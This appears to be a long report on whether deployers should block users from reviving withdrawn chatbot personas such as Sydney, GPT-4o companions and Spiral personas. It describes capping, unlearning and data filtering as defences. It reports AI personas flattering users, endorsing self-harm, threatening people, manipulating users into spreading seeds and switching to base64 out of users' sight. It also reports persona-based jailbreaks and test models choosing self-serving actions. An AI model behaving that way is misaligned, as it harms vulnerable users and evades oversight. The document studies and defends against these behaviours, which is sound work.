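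To limit drift, the researchers used what they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the assistant axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activations lie along it, and τ is the lowest value allowed. Suppose v has length one and τ is 10. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 7, the minimum is −3, and the formula adds 3 units of v, which brings it back to 10. Unlike ordinary steering, capping changes the activations only when ⟨h, v⟩ falls below τ.

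Lu and colleagues set τ at about the average for ordinary assistant replies and applied the cap at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and sixteen of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested it on 1,100 prompts that use a persona to draw out harmful answers. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, and overall performance held up on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose this setting because it did well on these same tests, so the figure may slightly overstate the cap's effect. Without the cap, such prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working.

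The researchers also replayed several longer conversations with the cap on. In one, a simulated user became convinced they were developing a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Without the cap, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With the cap, it hedged and nudged the user toward healthier behaviour. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with the cap its reply acknowledged the distress and encouraged the user to talk to other people. These are only a few examples, but they are closer than the benchmark prompts to what people fear from a revived companion.

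The capped Qwen still played the broker but redirected or refused the unethical requests. A capped chatbot might likewise answer to the name Sydney without making the threats, which could be enough for a deployer that cares more about harm than about the name. Lu and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models or any that reason at length before answering, and they describe deploying the method in a live product as an open problem.

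### Editing a persona out

Unlearning usually means editing a trained model to remove particular content, such as a copyrighted book or someone's private details. Li and colleagues apply the idea to behaviour. Their edited model may still be able to describe sycophancy, but it should no longer flatter people when instructed to.

They define success strictly. Take all the system prompts that request a persona and all the questions that give a model a chance to show it. For a prompt c and a question x, let E(c, x) be how strongly the model's replies express the persona on average, from 0 to 1. The persona is inaccessible at a tolerance ε if

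E(c, x) ≤ ε for every such c and x.

A persona is inaccessible only if no prompt can bring it back, so a single prompt that still works is enough to fail this standard. Because no experiment can try every prompt, test results can only make inaccessibility more or less plausible.

Their benchmark covers six open-weight models and five personas: sycophantic, hallucinating (making things up), impolite, apathetic and evil. Each persona has a desirable counterpart, such as respectful for impolite. For each persona, an AI model wrote 200 questions, and the researchers set 50 aside for testing. Each of the six models answered the other 150 under five pairs of instructions, one asking for the persona and the other for its counterpart. For training, the researchers kept 400 pairs of replies in which both followed their instructions. They needed extra prompts to get enough examples of the evil persona.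 For the final test, they combined the 50 unused questions with five newly worded pairs of instructions to make 250 held-out contexts.

An AI judge then scored forgetting from 0 (the persona dominates every reply) to 100 (no trace of it remains). Other scores covered the counterpart, the quality of the replies, and general ability on four standard benchmarks.

An early experiment supports the claim that a persona is more than the specific sentences it produces. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B with the impolite persona and applied negative preference optimisation, an existing unlearning method that trains a model to make particular answers less likely. The model's score for reproducing its old rude replies fell from 0.219 to 0.042, but the forgetting score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100. The model had lost most of the old wording but was still rude in new words.

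That result came from a short run, though. In the main comparison, with more training and tuned settings, the same method scored 49.0 on the same model and persona, and 99.5 for sycophancy, but only 8.8 for hallucination. Training against particular answers can evidently remove a persona sometimes, but not reliably. In that short run, a cruder method had a much higher forgetting score, 73.7, but it had badly damaged the model. The judge could make sense of only 19 of its 250 replies, and their quality score was 1.1 out of 100.

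Li and colleagues' own method, PACE (Persona Contrastive Erasure), starts by computing a persona vector from the 400 pairs. It then looks at the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, just before the first word of the reply. Let t be how far that state lies along the persona vector when the prompt requests the persona. Let c now stand for the same measurement in the original model when the prompt requests the counterpart. Training minimises two quantities, or losses. The first is

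erasure loss = average of max(0, t − c + m)

where m is a safety margin. If t is 9, c is 2 and m is 1, the loss is 8, and training pushes t down. Once t reaches 1, the loss is zero and the pushing stops. The other loss keeps the model from losing its ability to answer at the same time:

anchoring loss = average of 1 − cos(T, C)

T and C are what remains of the two internal states after removing the part along the persona vector. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way, so the anchoring loss pulls the model toward the state from which it would have given a good answer to the same question. The total loss is the erasure loss plus λ times the anchoring loss, where λ sets the anchoring's weight. In one comparison on Gemma-4-12B's sycophancy, combining the two losses worked better than using either alone, with a forgetting score of 59.2 against 18.3 for erasure and 14.9 for anchoring.

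The main results, with tuned settings for the three smaller models, are below. Each entry gives the forgetting score before and after the edit.

| Model | Sycophantic | Hallucinating | Impolite | Apathetic | Evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 → 100 | 13.1 → 93.6 | 3.7 → 100 | 41.2 → 100 | 64.1 → 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5 → 79.6 | 5.2 → 94.2 | 0 → 100 | 21.5 → 100 | 83.4 → 97.6 |
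| Gemma-4-12B | 0.2 → 77.9 | 7.9 → 75.5 | 0 → 100 | 33.4 → 100 | 26.9 → 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.8 → 100 | 36.6 → 98.9 | 4.5 → 100 | 35.8 → 100 | 93.7 → 99.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 → 52.8 | 11.2 → 86.3 | 0 → 83.2 | 25.7 → 100 | 24.1 → 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.5 → 100 | 17.2 → 86.1 | 22.5 → 100 | 69.6 → 100 | 72.8 → 99.7 |

These effects are large, and the edited models usually still wrote usable answers. Some starting scores for evil were high because the original model already refused to play the part, so the edit had little to remove. The lowest score after an edit was 52.8, for sycophancy in Gemma-4-31B. In one test, a user planned to take out a variable-rate mortgage because a friend had said that fixed rates were for suckers, and the edited model still praised the user's judgement.

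The scores can also overstate the quality of the replies. The judge gave the edited Gemma-4-12B 75 for forgetting, even though its answer to the same user included "Your conclusion is correct and well-reasoned" near the start. The edited Llama-3.1-8B got 100 for a reply that avoided flattery but barely answered the user. The reply was that it couldn't advise taking out such a mortgage but could provide information instead.

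The models lost some general ability after the edits. Llama-3.1-8B started with an average of 68.7 on the four benchmarks and ended between 63.8 and 66.1, depending on the persona removed. Some averages barely moved and a few rose slightly, but an average can hide a larger loss on a single test. Removing impoliteness, for example, lowered Gemma-4-12B's score on a test of general knowledge by almost 14 points. Among the larger models, removing apathy took Qwen3.8-27B from 70.0 to 58.9 and Gemma-4-31B from 79.2 to 66.4. A deployer would probably not accept losses of that size to remove one unwanted manner. Nobody knows how the losses add up over several personas, because Li and colleagues removed only one at a time.

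Repeated attempts also brought some of the behaviour back. When the researchers counted the worst of the edited Llama-3.1-8B's replies to each question, its forgetting score fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy and from 90.5 to 70.5 for hallucination. Scores for the other three personas stayed above 91. So the edit made sycophancy much harder to bring out, but not strictly inaccessible.

The edit itself is fast. For Llama-3.1-8B, one pass through the training pairs took about 30 seconds on a single high-end processor, and the full procedure uses three passes. Collecting the pairs and testing the edited model take longer, and a commercial model may be far larger. Even so, the speed advantage of adding a blocklist entry may be smaller than it first seems.

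The open-weight argument is also unproven. Anyone who can download an edited model can train it further, and Li and colleagues say they have not yet tested the effect of such training.

### Keeping a persona out of the training data

A developer could instead try to keep the next model from learning the character. Adele Lopez proposed this in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) for Spiralism, a quasi-religious set of ideas about spirals, recursion and machine awareness that Lopez thinks certain chatbot personas largely invented. Those personas and their users posted long manifestos online, many of them explicitly meant to get Spiralism into the training data of later models, so Lopez urged AI companies to leave it out. The recommendation was for the worst case, in which the personas are deliberately making it easier for successors to appear, though Lopez thought a less deliberate explanation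 more likely.

Removing transcripts alone from the training data would probably not be enough. In an experiment described by Marks and colleagues, Berglund and others trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. If a description can teach a model a character's habits, a developer trying to keep Sydney out would have to remove the press coverage as well. That would leave the model of little use to anyone researching what happened at Microsoft in 2023.

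Nobody seems to have tested filtering Spiralism out of training data. The closest controlled experiment, in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), used a much broader filter. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different versions of the same data. For one version, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with unfriendly fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the main training data. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival at its developers' expense. The model trained on unfiltered data chose that action 45% of the time on the main set of questions, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered data.

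Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Another model was trained on the unfiltered data plus about 1% extra synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems behaving well. It chose the bad action only 9% of the time, and much of this difference remained after post-training. Marks and colleagues also favour adding good AI characters to the training data. For a withdrawn persona, this suggests that a developer may achieve more by writing about how its current assistant behaves than by trying to remove every mention of the old one.

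One result counts against removal. Tice and colleagues trained another model on extra stories about AI misbehaving. After post-training, it was less prone to bad choices than the model trained on ordinary data. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. If the same is true of characters, a model that has never read about Sydney could be harder to train out of acting like Sydney. That is speculative, since the experiment used small models and tested them on questions about AI safety, not on imitating a character.

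Filtering training data is also a way of screening text, so it will miss some of what it looks for and remove some harmless material. But its mistakes do less harm, because a wrongly removed document is one of a vast number and its removal doesn't interrupt anyone's conversation. The bigger limitation is that filtering helps mainly when a user needs the model's existing knowledge of the character, as with a short seed or a bare name, and a pasted transcript supplies that knowledge. Lopez conceded that even if every major company suppressed these personas, they would remain available through open models and the seeds and persona files that users share.

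### Named characters, and people who want to portray them

The unlearning experiments covered general traits that a system prompt explicitly requests. Sydney is a specific combination of affection, grievance, threats and claims about wanting to be alive, and a user can bring it back with pages of dialogue and no instruction. Li and colleagues did test five-turn conversations, in which the forgetting score for sycophancy stayed at 94.5 or above. But the history in those conversations consisted of the edited model's own replies, which were already free of most flattery, whereas a Sydney transcript would fill the history with Sydney's lines.

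A deployer could try the same method on a named character, with Sydney as the target and the current assistant as the counterpart, though no one appears to have published such an attempt. It might work, since the method needs only pairs of contrasting replies. But if the directions for different traits overlap, an edit against Sydney's neediness could also weaken the model's portrayal of other affectionate characters, whom nobody wants to remove.

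Some people have good reasons to want the character itself. A novelist may be writing about a jealous chatbot, and a teacher may want students to question a simulated Sydney in a class on how AI products fail. In their scoring rules, Li and colleagues instruct the judge not to count dark fiction as evil. They also write that unlearning should leave unrelated personas intact, but the only other persona they measured was the desirable counterpart, so their results don't show whether an edited model can still write a convincing villain.

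Activation capping has a similar gap in its testing. Lu and colleagues found that requests for a specific authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant, and poets and bards sit near the far end of the axis. A cap would therefore act on this kind of writing, but none of their four benchmarks tested it. However, a deployer can switch a cap off for a fiction-writing product or a particular classroom. To make the same exception after unlearning, it would have to keep an unedited copy of the model and decide who may use it.

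## The case for letting people bring a persona back

Many of the people who paste old transcripts into a chatbot want to bring back a companion or writing partner they used every day until a company withdrew it, rather than Sydney. Those who defend the practice think deployers should allow it unless a particular persona does harm. They say that users suffer a real loss when the character goes, whether of a relationship or of work built around it, and that the transcripts belong to the users. Some add that the persona itself may matter morally. Defenders also expect people who are refused to go elsewhere, often to a service or a home computer with fewer safeguards.

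Much of the public argument has been about GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT twice.

### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it without warning from ChatGPT for most users on August 7, 2025, the day it released GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* described some users who had lost a tool their work depended on and others who felt they had lost someone. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user credited the model with helping them through anxiety and depression. Within three days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back. He called it "a mistake" to have suddenly withdrawn models that people relied on in their work. Platformer argued that AI companies should give several months' notice, except where a model poses a catastrophic risk, and should look for ways to keep old models online for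 longer.

GPT-4o came back only for paying users. In late September some of them noticed that ChatGPT switched to a different model when a conversation turned emotional, even though they had selected GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this was a safety measure, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

On January 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move creative work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It added that its newer models now offered more warmth and an adjustable tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put that at about 100,000 people. According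 to QbitAI, petitioners called the 0.1% figure misleading because ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 automatically and free users couldn't select GPT-4o.

Some users built replacements before the deadline. They connected to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, a paid interface that lets programmers use a model from their own software, and used the original model to train their own versions. API users can write the system prompt and attach saved transcripts, so a home-made companion could closely resemble the old one for as long as OpenAI kept serving the model.

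OpenAI has been closing this route one version at a time. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, chatgpt-4o-latest left the API on February 17, 2026, and the original version from May 2024 was due to follow on October 23. On October 14, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down the last two standard versions on January 14, 2027. Copies that customers have fine-tuned on OpenAI's platform will stop working when their base model does. The company says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, but this time it gave three. In one thread on OpenAI's community forum, users complained about the short notice. In others, users asked the company to keep a familiar text-to-speech voice and worried that losing an old image model would spoil the look of a game.

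The campaign to save GPT-4o has asked for less over time. An April 2025 petition to keep the model available had 23,930 signatures by October 11, 2026. A second petition, from February 2026, for OpenAI to release the model's weights (its trained parameters) for non-commercial research had 472. Later that month, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with several hundred paper cranes. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least a promise not to delete them. On October 7, a supporter called BlueBeba asked again for the weights, without the training data or methods, and compared this to wanting a finished dish without the recipe. OpenAI had not responded when QbitAI published its article.

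Releasing the weights would go much further than letting people paste transcripts, since users would have the original model and OpenAI could no longer intervene when it harmed someone. The coalition argued that OpenAI had itself rated GPT-4o as low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, but those ratings don't cover the usual complaint that the model flattered people and encouraged their worst ideas.

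### What the #Keep4o posts were about

Lai (2026), in *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, examined what the protesters wrote during the first removal. The study, which appeared at CHI, a conference on how people use computers, covered 1,482 public English-language posts from 381 accounts on X, all with the hashtag #keep4o and dated August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read all the posts, developed ten categories, and marked each post with every category that applied. Their markings agreed closely.

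About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Both figures include the 6% that did both. Well over half the posts fitted none of the ten categories. People who wrote about work had spent a lot of time learning the model's quirks and building routines around them, and one called its sudden loss a huge blow to their creative business. People who wrote about companionship often used the name they had given the model, and one was sorry not to have been able to say goodbye to "Hugh".

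Lai then used word lists to test whether posts that complained about losing a choice were more likely to demand rights. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest. The language of grief and friendship was only slightly more common in posts that mentioned a loss of choice, and the difference could have been due to chance. Of the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", 51.6% used the language of rights. Lai treats this figure as suggestive because it comes from so few posts.

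These numbers have limits. The average account posted about four times, so the study has far fewer than 1,482 separate opinions, and people who post under a protest hashtag are mostly unhappy already. The link between "forced" and "rights" may also just reflect that the same sort of person uses both words. Still, the results fit Altman's admission that the suddenness was a mistake, and they suggest that a company can avoid some of the anger by giving people notice and options. Lai recommends archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. A filter that refuses old transcripts would prevent people from carrying anything over that way.

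Surprisingly few of the posts were about moving a companion to another service. Lai attributes this to users seeing the companion as inseparable from the model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one of them wrote. Lai contrasts this with Jaime Banks's study of Soulmate, a companion app that closed, in which some users thought of their companions as portable and tried to "reincarnate" them elsewhere. The timing may be a simpler explanation. Lai's data cover nine days, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back during them, so people had good reason to campaign and little reason to move. When the second removal approached in 2026, some users did start building replacements.

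### Whether the persona itself matters

Some people object to withdrawals for the sake of the AI. *On Deprecations* (Tessera and Janus, 2025) argues, roughly, that language models have a non-negligible chance of having moral status, that ending public access to one is at least partly irreversible, and that keeping it available costs little. It concludes that companies should avoid retiring models while the uncertainty lasts. It also disputes that retirement saves much money, and points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in high demand when Anthropic withdrew it.

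Although a company can store a model's weights and restart it later, Tessera and Janus argue that storage preserves the model's potential behaviour but not its place in the world. While the model is offline, its conversations stop, its users find other tools, and the communities around it drift apart. Tessera and Janus also suggest that even if models only act as though they have experiences, mistreating something that seems sentient might dull people's empathy.

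This argument supports persona revival less than it first appears to, because it is really a case for keeping the old model running. Tessera and Janus argue that a model's identity lies mainly in its weights and that a newer model does not continue an older one from the same company. If they are right, a new model reading GPT-4o's transcripts is a different entity playing a part, and blocking it takes nothing from GPT-4o.

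Revival matters more if the persona, rather than the model, is what counts. Lopez, in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, treats the persona as the agent and the model as mostly the material it runs on. On that view, a faithful enough transcript might restore the same agent on another company's model. Lopez thought most of the Spiral personas harmed their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, but offered to archive persona files for people who had decided their relationship with a companion was unhealthy but still cared about it. Lopez hoped to run the archived personas together in a community if funding allowed. One commenter suggested that users who spread these personas may believe they are giving humanitarian aid to fellow sentient beings, and that this would be misguided altruism rather than parasitism.

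Nobody knows which of these views is right, or whether a persona can be harmed at all. But a text archive is cheap, and a deployer could keep one even if it refused to let its current models play the characters in it. That would leave the question open for later, though it wouldn't help a user who wants to talk to the companion now.

### Companies already help people do this

Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* is a support page for people who miss a retired Claude model. It recommends trying newer models before the old one is retired, and comparing them on the conversations that matter most to the user. It also recommends turning on memory, letting Claude search past chats, and putting custom instructions and background material into a project. Someone who can't describe what they liked about the old model can ask Claude to review their favourite conversations and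 write instructions for itself.

These are almost the same methods that people on OpenAI's forum had worked out to bring back their companions. The instructions that Claude writes from old conversations would be a short persona file. Anthropic's purpose is milder, since it talks about tone, talkativeness and style and never suggests that the new model should claim to be the old one. It also encourages people to explore what the newer models do better. But a text filter would have trouble telling a user who wants the old warmth from one who wants the old character, because both would supply the same transcripts.

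OpenAI's products do something similar by default. Old GPT-4o conversations stayed in people's accounts after the model was retired, and ChatGPT now continues them with newer models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Anyone who adds a message to one therefore gives a new model a transcript of the old persona. To refuse such transcripts, OpenAI would have to stop people from continuing their own chats or make an exception for text already stored in their accounts. The exception would let one user continue a conversation that another user could not paste in.

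Anthropic concedes that its suggestions "can only go so far" toward replicating a particular model, and says it hopes to make past models public again someday. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists, and it kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026, QbitAI reported.

### China's withdrawn characters

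In the summer of 2026, the companies behind three large Chinese chatbots withdrew characters that users had set up themselves, just before the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services took effect. Five government agencies had issued the Measures in April, and they came into force on July 15, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

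*元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能，AI拟人互动新规将施行* (甄, 2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily report, describes the main provisions of the Measures. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research unless these involve such interaction. Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners, and they need a parent's consent before offering other human-like interaction to children under 14. They must submit a safety assessment when they launch such a service, or when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They also may not pander to users excessively or induce emotional dependence in ways that damage users' real relationships. None of these provisions bans companion characters for adults.

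The companies went further than that. Tencent's Yuanbao removed its characters on June 30, and on July 3 ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would do the same on July 15. 吕 (2026), in *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”*, reported for the business outlet Yicai that people familiar with the industry saw this as a way to comply with the Measures, because companies could not review the vast number of user-made characters on a general chatbot to the required standard. Users complained that the companies could have checked people's identities to keep minors out, or charged adults for access. Doubao kept the old data until October 15 and directed users to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, where they could still create characters. Some users asked how moving the activity to a different app solved the problem.

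姜 (2026), in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover, gone this summer"), interviewed more than ten people about what happened next. A woman who went by Yezi had a companion modelled on her former boyfriend. She paid to export 35,000 messages, condensed them into a few thousand characters of essential memories, and rebuilt him on a role-playing app within days. The new version had no sense of time, so he no longer told her to go to bed or stayed up late with her. He seemed to have no life of his own and talked only about hers. Yezi was happy anyway because he was still there.

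Xiaojing, a graduate student, had talked to her companion for 673 days. Someone else had created him as a public character, so she couldn't transfer the chat log. She wrote out his personality by hand and tried it on another service, but his replies were incoherent, and she gave up. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant, never tried to move hers. She had just told him she was coming home to cook when the app notified her that he had been deleted. At night she reread their old conversations until she fell asleep.

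Other people had recreated the dead. *发送“爷爷”后收到红色感叹号* (2026), from the Shanghai outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), reported on Luo Mengmeng, whose grandfather died of lung cancer in 2023. She described his personality and habits to Doubao and paid someone to clone his voice from old messages. Just after midnight on July 15, she typed "Grandpa" and received a red exclamation mark and a notice that she could no longer send messages. The article called such losses a second farewell.

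Many of the protesters avoided talking about love. They denied being emotionally dependent on the characters and said they were defending their "digital intellectual property". Some chose this argument as a tactic because they expected outsiders to be more sympathetic to it. The ownership claim has some merit, because one woman had spent three days adjusting her character's personality, vocabulary and intonation, and users had written about half of every conversation. But Xiaojing's companion was a video game character set up by a stranger, and Yezi's copied a real man's looks and voice, so these users have a stronger claim to the conversations than to the characters.

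Owning a conversation surely includes being able to keep it. The companies handled this badly, since neither Doubao nor Qwen seems to have offered a simple way to download everything at once. It is much less clear whether ownership also entitles users to have a company's model act on the text. A company can respect users' right to keep their conversations by providing a full export, and still decline to have its model act on them.

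Nobody seems to have reported whether Doubao and Qwen now refuse when a user pastes in an old character's description and asks the general assistant to play it. The Measures give the companies a reason to refuse, because an assistant falls outside the rules only if it avoids ongoing emotional interaction. If the assistants do refuse, this is already a large trial of blocking persona revival in China; otherwise, the companies have removed a menu of characters that users can still revive.

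### Where people go after a refusal

Some of the Chinese users loaded their chat logs into programs on their own computers. Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, released a free export tool three days before the shutdown. More than 200 people saved the instructions, and dozens left comments saying they had revived their companions. In the United States, some GPT-4o users had turned to the API. Lopez found that people often moved Spiral personas from ChatGPT to other companies' models, in many cases because the persona suggested it.

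These destinations often have fewer protections. Someone who reaches GPT-4o through the API presumably avoids ChatGPT's switch to a safer model in emotional conversations. The Chinese Measures require a special mode for minors with time limits and reminders about real life, but a program on a teenager's own computer has no such mode unless somebody adds it. This is a practical concern because minors were among the people protesting against the withdrawals.

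Displacement can also take people to a service that suits them better. Maoxiang offers companion characters openly, so the Measures presumably apply to it in full, and ByteDance can review its characters and check users' ages. A general assistant that plays a companion only because someone pasted in an old transcript may be less supervised. The effect of a refusal on someone's safety therefore depends on where they go next, and a deployer can influence that by suggesting a destination, as Doubao did.

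### Whether friction helps people stop

Those who favour blocking reasonably reply that many people will not move their companion elsewhere. Moving one takes effort and sometimes money, and some people will give up when they meet an obstacle.

The dispute over OpenAI's 0.1% figure supports this. If the petitioners are right about why the figure was so low, modest obstacles kept most of the interested people away. The campaign's petition counts are weak evidence for the same conclusion. About fifty times as many people signed the petition to keep GPT-4o in the product as signed the one for its weights, which most of them would have struggled to run at home. But the product petition had been open much longer.

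In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez traced the vast majority of Spiral persona cases to GPT-4o. The most intense phase, when AI wrote almost everything on some users' accounts, peaked in June and July 2025, before OpenAI removed the model in August. Free users never got GPT-4o back. This is consistent with friction working, but online crazes also fade by themselves. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half still produced a persona of the right kind. Removing GPT-4o probably did more to prevent new personas from appearing unprompted than to stop people who wanted an old one back. A block on known text would instead affect only people who are trying to bring a persona back.

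A poor copy may also help someone let go. Xiaojing said goodbye after hers failed, and she might not have if it had been convincing. Yezi kept her copy, though it was also worse than the original. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* quotes a critic named Terre, who saw the movement to save GPT-4o as evidence of the problem because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. That may be partly true, but people also protest losing things that are good for them. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills. She expected healthy users to cope with losing one, while the most attached might grieve as they would for a friend.

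Simple arithmetic shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that a share h of the people who revive a persona in a mainstream chatbot come to harm. If the deployer blocks them all, a share m move elsewhere, and a share H of those who move come to harm. Leaving aside the distress of the loss itself, the block reduces the total harm only if

m × H < h

If harm is three times as likely elsewhere, the block helps only if fewer than a third of people move. The result also depends on who moves. Suppose that all the harm falls on the most attached tenth of users, and that they are the ones who leave. Then m is 0.1 and H is ten times h, even if the new service is as safe as the old one. The block prevents no harm in this case, because the people it deters would not have been harmed anyway.

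No one has published figures for m or H. A deployer could estimate m by introducing a block for a randomly chosen group of users first, then comparing how many in each group stop, reword the text or close their accounts. To estimate H, it would have to ask both the people who left and those who stayed about their sleep, mood and relationships several months later.

ByteDance runs both Doubao and Maoxiang, so it may already have the data to count how many people who lost a character in July opened the other app, and to see whether they then spent more or less time with a companion than before. This data would not cover anyone who had moved to a program on their own computer. Researchers would have to find those people through surveys, and might start with the comments under Xue's instructions.

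## How much harm a revived persona does

Nobody has measured h, the share of people who come to harm when they revive a persona, and any estimate depends on what counts as harm. A revived persona may hurt its user by reinforcing false beliefs, encouraging dependence or responding badly in a crisis. It may also hurt other people through threats, extremist posts or its user's later actions. It also reduces the deployer's control over what its product says, which can embarrass the company without injuring anyone. Most of the evidence concerns harm to users, and most of that evidence comes from personas running on the models that first produced them.

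### Lopez's study of Spiral personas

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, from September 2025, is still the fullest description of how these personas affect people. Adele Lopez went through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. She didn't use AI to find or record cases because a model might tamper with the results. She later said she had recorded 115 cases, some of which involved no delusions, and guessed with little confidence that there were 2,000 to 10,000 in all.

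Lopez found almost nothing that fitted the pattern before January 2025, and then a surge at the start of April. She described a typical course, though the timing and order varied:

- **April:** A user reports that their chatbot has "awakened". In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed from the internet.
- **May:** The user introduces the persona on Reddit, usually with a long manifesto that the persona wrote. Such pairs call themselves dyads. The user's earlier interests fade from the account.
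- **June:** The pair starts a project, such as spreading seeds, founding an online community or campaigning for AI rights.
- **July:** AI-written posts peak, including long exchanges with other people's personas. In one exchange, the personas switched to base64, an encoding that people can't read at a glance, so their users presumably no longer knew what they were passing on.
- **August:** Many users return to their old interests. Some had caught the persona in a blatant lie, and OpenAI had just removed GPT-4o.

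Lopez first called the project stage very consistent, but her March 2026 follow-up, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, reports it in about 30% of cases.

Seeds started some of these relationships, and persona files kept them going when a chat ended or the user changed models. Most files were for private use, although some users shared theirs widely. One pair spread seeds containing explicit instructions to overwrite the reader's basic picture of reality. Lopez had only one transcript, about 100,000 words long, that seemed to give a complete story. In it, a seed produced a persona at once, and Lopez thinks the persona then manipulated the user into spreading seeds. She couldn't tell which saved memories or custom instructions, if any, had also affected the chat.

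Lopez tested seeds on GPT-5 and judged them by the general feel of the replies. Half of the seeds worked, which shows that a persona of the right type appeared, but not that the persona would have harmed anyone.

Lopez attributed harm to most of the personas, including an inflated sense of importance and false beliefs, but she thought psychosis was the exception. The outcomes she saw ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. She tried writing that most cases were harmless but found she couldn't honestly say so. When a reader objected that she had no data to call most cases clearly parasitic, she agreed she might have overstated it and edited the post. CivAI still writes in its version that most seem harmful, and adds manic states and chatbot addiction to the list of harms.

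The study can't give a rate of harm because a Reddit search misses people who talk to a chatbot without posting about it, whether it helps or hurts them. Lopez named heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group of other ChatGPT users. She alone decided which accounts counted and which users had come to harm, and she relied on their posts without interviewing them.

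Her follow-up reports that about half the accounts she tracked had stopped posting Spiral material since August 2025. The other half hadn't necessarily revived their personas elsewhere, because paying users could still talk to GPT-4o itself until three weeks before the article came out.

### Whether the text or the user's belief does the work

The commenter nostalgebraist, who saw the users' behavior as misguided altruism rather than parasitism, raised the longest objection to Lopez's account. nostalgebraist argued that she had described the strange texts closely but neglected the users' belief that sentient beings had written them. nostalgebraist compared her post to an account of Christianity as a peculiar text that makes its hosts build large halls and read aloud to each other, with no mention that Christians think it is true. nostalgebraist also found the Spiral texts intensely boring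 as fiction, which suggested that people valued them because they believed sentient beings had written them.

Lopez agreed that many users acted out of altruism and curiosity, and she had left out their specific delusions to protect them from hostile attention. But she thought the relationship could still be parasitic, since an ant infected by a fungus might also feel happy and want to share the feeling. Her test was whether the user came to harm. She also thought that the AI made people feel special, and that this drove them as much as altruism did. Another commenter doubted that the AI had caused this feeling, because people prone to such episodes often have it beforehand.

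A third commenter defended the parasite view by arguing that an idea can spread in the same way whether or not it is true. nostalgebraist replied that someone still has to explain why this text spreads when thousands of others don't, and that the explanation will involve human psychology. That seems right about why the text spreads, but it doesn't establish how much harm results.

The disagreement matters to a deployer. If the harm comes mostly from the user's belief, refusing a transcript leaves that belief in place, and may even strengthen it in a user who thinks the company is silencing a conscious being. A model that reads the transcript and disagrees with it might do more good. One user quoted by CivAI had believed for six months that their ChatGPT persona might be conscious. They stopped believing this after consulting Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was less willing to accept the story and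 questioned its claims more.

### What the parasite comparison predicts

The 2026 essay *Persona Parasitology* takes Lopez's comparison literally enough to derive predictions from it. It treats the spreading pattern of text and ideas as the parasite, and the persona as a symptom. A gentle and sincere persona could therefore belong to a pattern that does a lot of damage.

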